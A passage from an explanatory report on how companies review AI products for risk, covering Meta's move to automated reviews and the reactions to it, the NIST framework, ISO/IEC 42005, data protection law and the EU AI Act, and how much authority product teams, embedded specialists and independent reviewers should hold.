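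Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the two sides mostly agree about the procedure. They disagree about whether applying a rule counts as deciding. A rule written by people is useful only if it fits the project, and the software determines whether it does from the information the product team provides. For example, the neighbourhood assistant could follow a sound rule about deleting users' data on request and still tell a burglar that a house is empty.

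The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected to the use of AI itself. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argued that AI can only repeat patterns, so it would copy Meta's past approvals and miss new risks. The claim that it would miss new risks is too strong, because language models suggested harms that people had missed in the workshops and experiments on harm scenarios, and models have improved since.

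The worry about past approvals is more serious, even if people write all the rules. Meta says that when a new product falls outside its existing requirements, as some AI products do, senior experts decide what to do and turn their decision into a requirement. Experts therefore review the first chatbot of its kind, but later ones may get only an automated check against that requirement. If the experts were too lenient the first time, the software will repeat their mistake whenever it applies the requirement.

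#### What has happened since

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying that technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100, citing Business Insider. It also urges caution about the cause, because the public parts of the company's memo mentioned automated processes and not AI, and Meta had hired heavily in the years before.

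The cuts seem to have affected the teams responsible for complying with a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under which Meta paid $5 billion over privacy violations. According to a letter from EPIC, the resulting order requires a review or risk assessment of every new or modified product that uses consumer data. Meta must therefore keep doing these reviews, however it staffs them. In a November letter about scam advertisements, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2025) accused Meta of drastically cutting safety staff, including those who do the reviews the FTC requires.

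Meta gave its own account the following March in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Protti (2026), its chief compliance and privacy officer for products. Protti writes that in most cases AI now does a "first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. He wants a culture in which "manual processes are the fallback", which confirms NPR's point about the default. He doesn't say whether the experts check every automated result or only a sample.

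The software also fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements, and scans proposals and code while engineers are still working. That could be an improvement. Protti says the results are clear and the reviews are faster and more accurate, but gives no figures for the time saved or the problems caught or missed.

In August 2026, 19 members of the House of Representatives called the automated reviews a danger to that year's elections in a letter to Meta (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026). They feared that changes to what voters see would go live with fewer people able to raise concerns. But their 90% figure came from NPR's report the year before, and none of their nine questions to Meta was about risk review. More than a year after the change, the public still has no good evidence on whether the change has let more harm through.

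### What laws and standards require, and when

Most legal duties begin only when a company handles personal data, releases a system or starts using one. At the idea stage, the clearest guidance is voluntary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out what a system is for, who it could affect and how. After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Under "manage", it should then use test results to decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. Microsoft organises its own process around the same four functions and adds a separate release stage.

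ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals, groups and society. It recommends that the organisation itself decide when in a system's life to do an assessment, when to repeat it, who is responsible and who approves the result. The organisation should also set thresholds for sensitive uses that need closer attention and for uses that it restricts. The neighbourhood company's form and three levels would be a simple way to do this. Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires companies that want a certificate to have an impact assessment process.

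European and British data protection law requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. The neighbourhood assistant would probably need one before the team runs even a prototype on residents' real posts, because that already counts as processing. A prototype that uses only invented posts would not need one.

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, and imposes much lighter ones on everything else. The list includes software for hiring people, marking exams, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits. The provider of a high-risk system, which develops it and offers it under its own name, must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also test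 the system before release, against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.

The Act doesn't require a meeting at the idea stage, and a company that drops an idea has no obligations under these rules. But the provider has to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, which is hard if the work starts a week before launch.

Some organisations must assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. They must set out who could be affected and how, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs.

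The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. For the listed uses, these duties, including the fundamental-rights assessment, now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, they start on 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, for example, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

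The Act's list of high-risk uses would be a poor substitute for a company's own intake questions. It doesn't include image editors or chatbots that answer questions about a neighbourhood, so a company that reviewed only the listed uses would have missed both Grok's image editing and the neighbourhood assistant. But one of the Act's smaller rules is worth copying. A provider that thinks its system isn't high-risk, even though it belongs to a listed area, has to write down why before release. A sentence explaining why each low-risk proposal was rated that way would give auditors something to check.

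### Who should have the authority

Meta's change automated work and moved authority from reviewers to product teams. EMARKETER, citing The Information, reported that Meta's privacy teams might also lose their say in whether to delay launches.

Product teams can reasonably decide most proposals themselves. They know the feature best, don't have to wait for anybody, and can't assume that a reviewer will catch their mistakes. But what companies reward can discourage careful review. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, draws on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives. One practitioner said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." Sometimes the team that built a model also checked its fairness. Meta says that privacy is now a core part of how it evaluates its engineers, which should help if it counts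 for as much as launching on time.

An embedded specialist is a member of the product team whose job is to look for harm. This person hears about an idea while it is still one line on a concept page, and can explain a rule in the team's own terms. A financial company in the interviews named an ethics lead for each project, reasoning that "If it's everyone's job, it's no one's job". The company found that people then raised concerns earlier.

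Early advice from a specialist may also save time. A legal adviser at another organisation described several pilot projects that worked technically but stalled over possible misuse. Nobody had discussed misuse at the start, though a specialist could have raised it in the first week.

However, a specialist who depends on the product manager for a promotion will find it hard to object. Some interviewees said that their AI teams had neither the time nor the political leverage to slow or stop a project. An embedded specialist should therefore report to someone outside the product group and be able to raise concerns there. Microsoft has a version of this arrangement, with responsible-AI "champions" in its product groups and a central office for sensitive uses.

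An independent body with a veto can protect people who have no other voice in the company, because its members lose nothing when a launch is delayed. It can also say no to a powerful executive, at least on paper. But fear of blame can make its members too cautious, and every additional body with a veto makes approval less likely. Boards can also have too little influence. Interviewees described well-meaning boards that had too few resources and gradually became irrelevant.

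Meta's history is also a reason not to trust human approval too much. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe an internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the chief ethicist. When people still did nearly all the reviews, outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly found problems that the company should have taken more seriously, a former employee told NPR.

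None of this evidence shows which arrangement is fastest or misses the fewest harms. The interviews include no figures for either, and the counts that Meta and Microsoft publish measure how many reviews they do. A company could learn more by recording how long each proposal took and, after any harm, which level of review the proposal had been assigned and whether anyone had raised the problem beforehand. If most of the harm comes from proposals rated low-risk, the company should fix the questions it uses to sort proposals. If most of it comes from features that had a deep review, and someone had warned of the problem, the reviewers need more power.

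Until there are better data, it makes sense to give reviewers more authority as the risk rises. Product teams can decide on low-risk proposals themselves, with audits. For medium-risk proposals, an embedded specialist can advise the team and escalate if it won't take the advice. For the few features that could do severe and permanent harm to outsiders, someone who isn't responsible for launches should have a veto, but only over versions that break a limit the company has already written down.

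In the neighbourhood company, that person could be a senior lawyer or a board member. They could stop any version of the assistant that combines posts about private individuals, even if the director wanted to build it. They couldn't stop the narrow version just because they disliked chatbots. The director would still choose among the remaining options.
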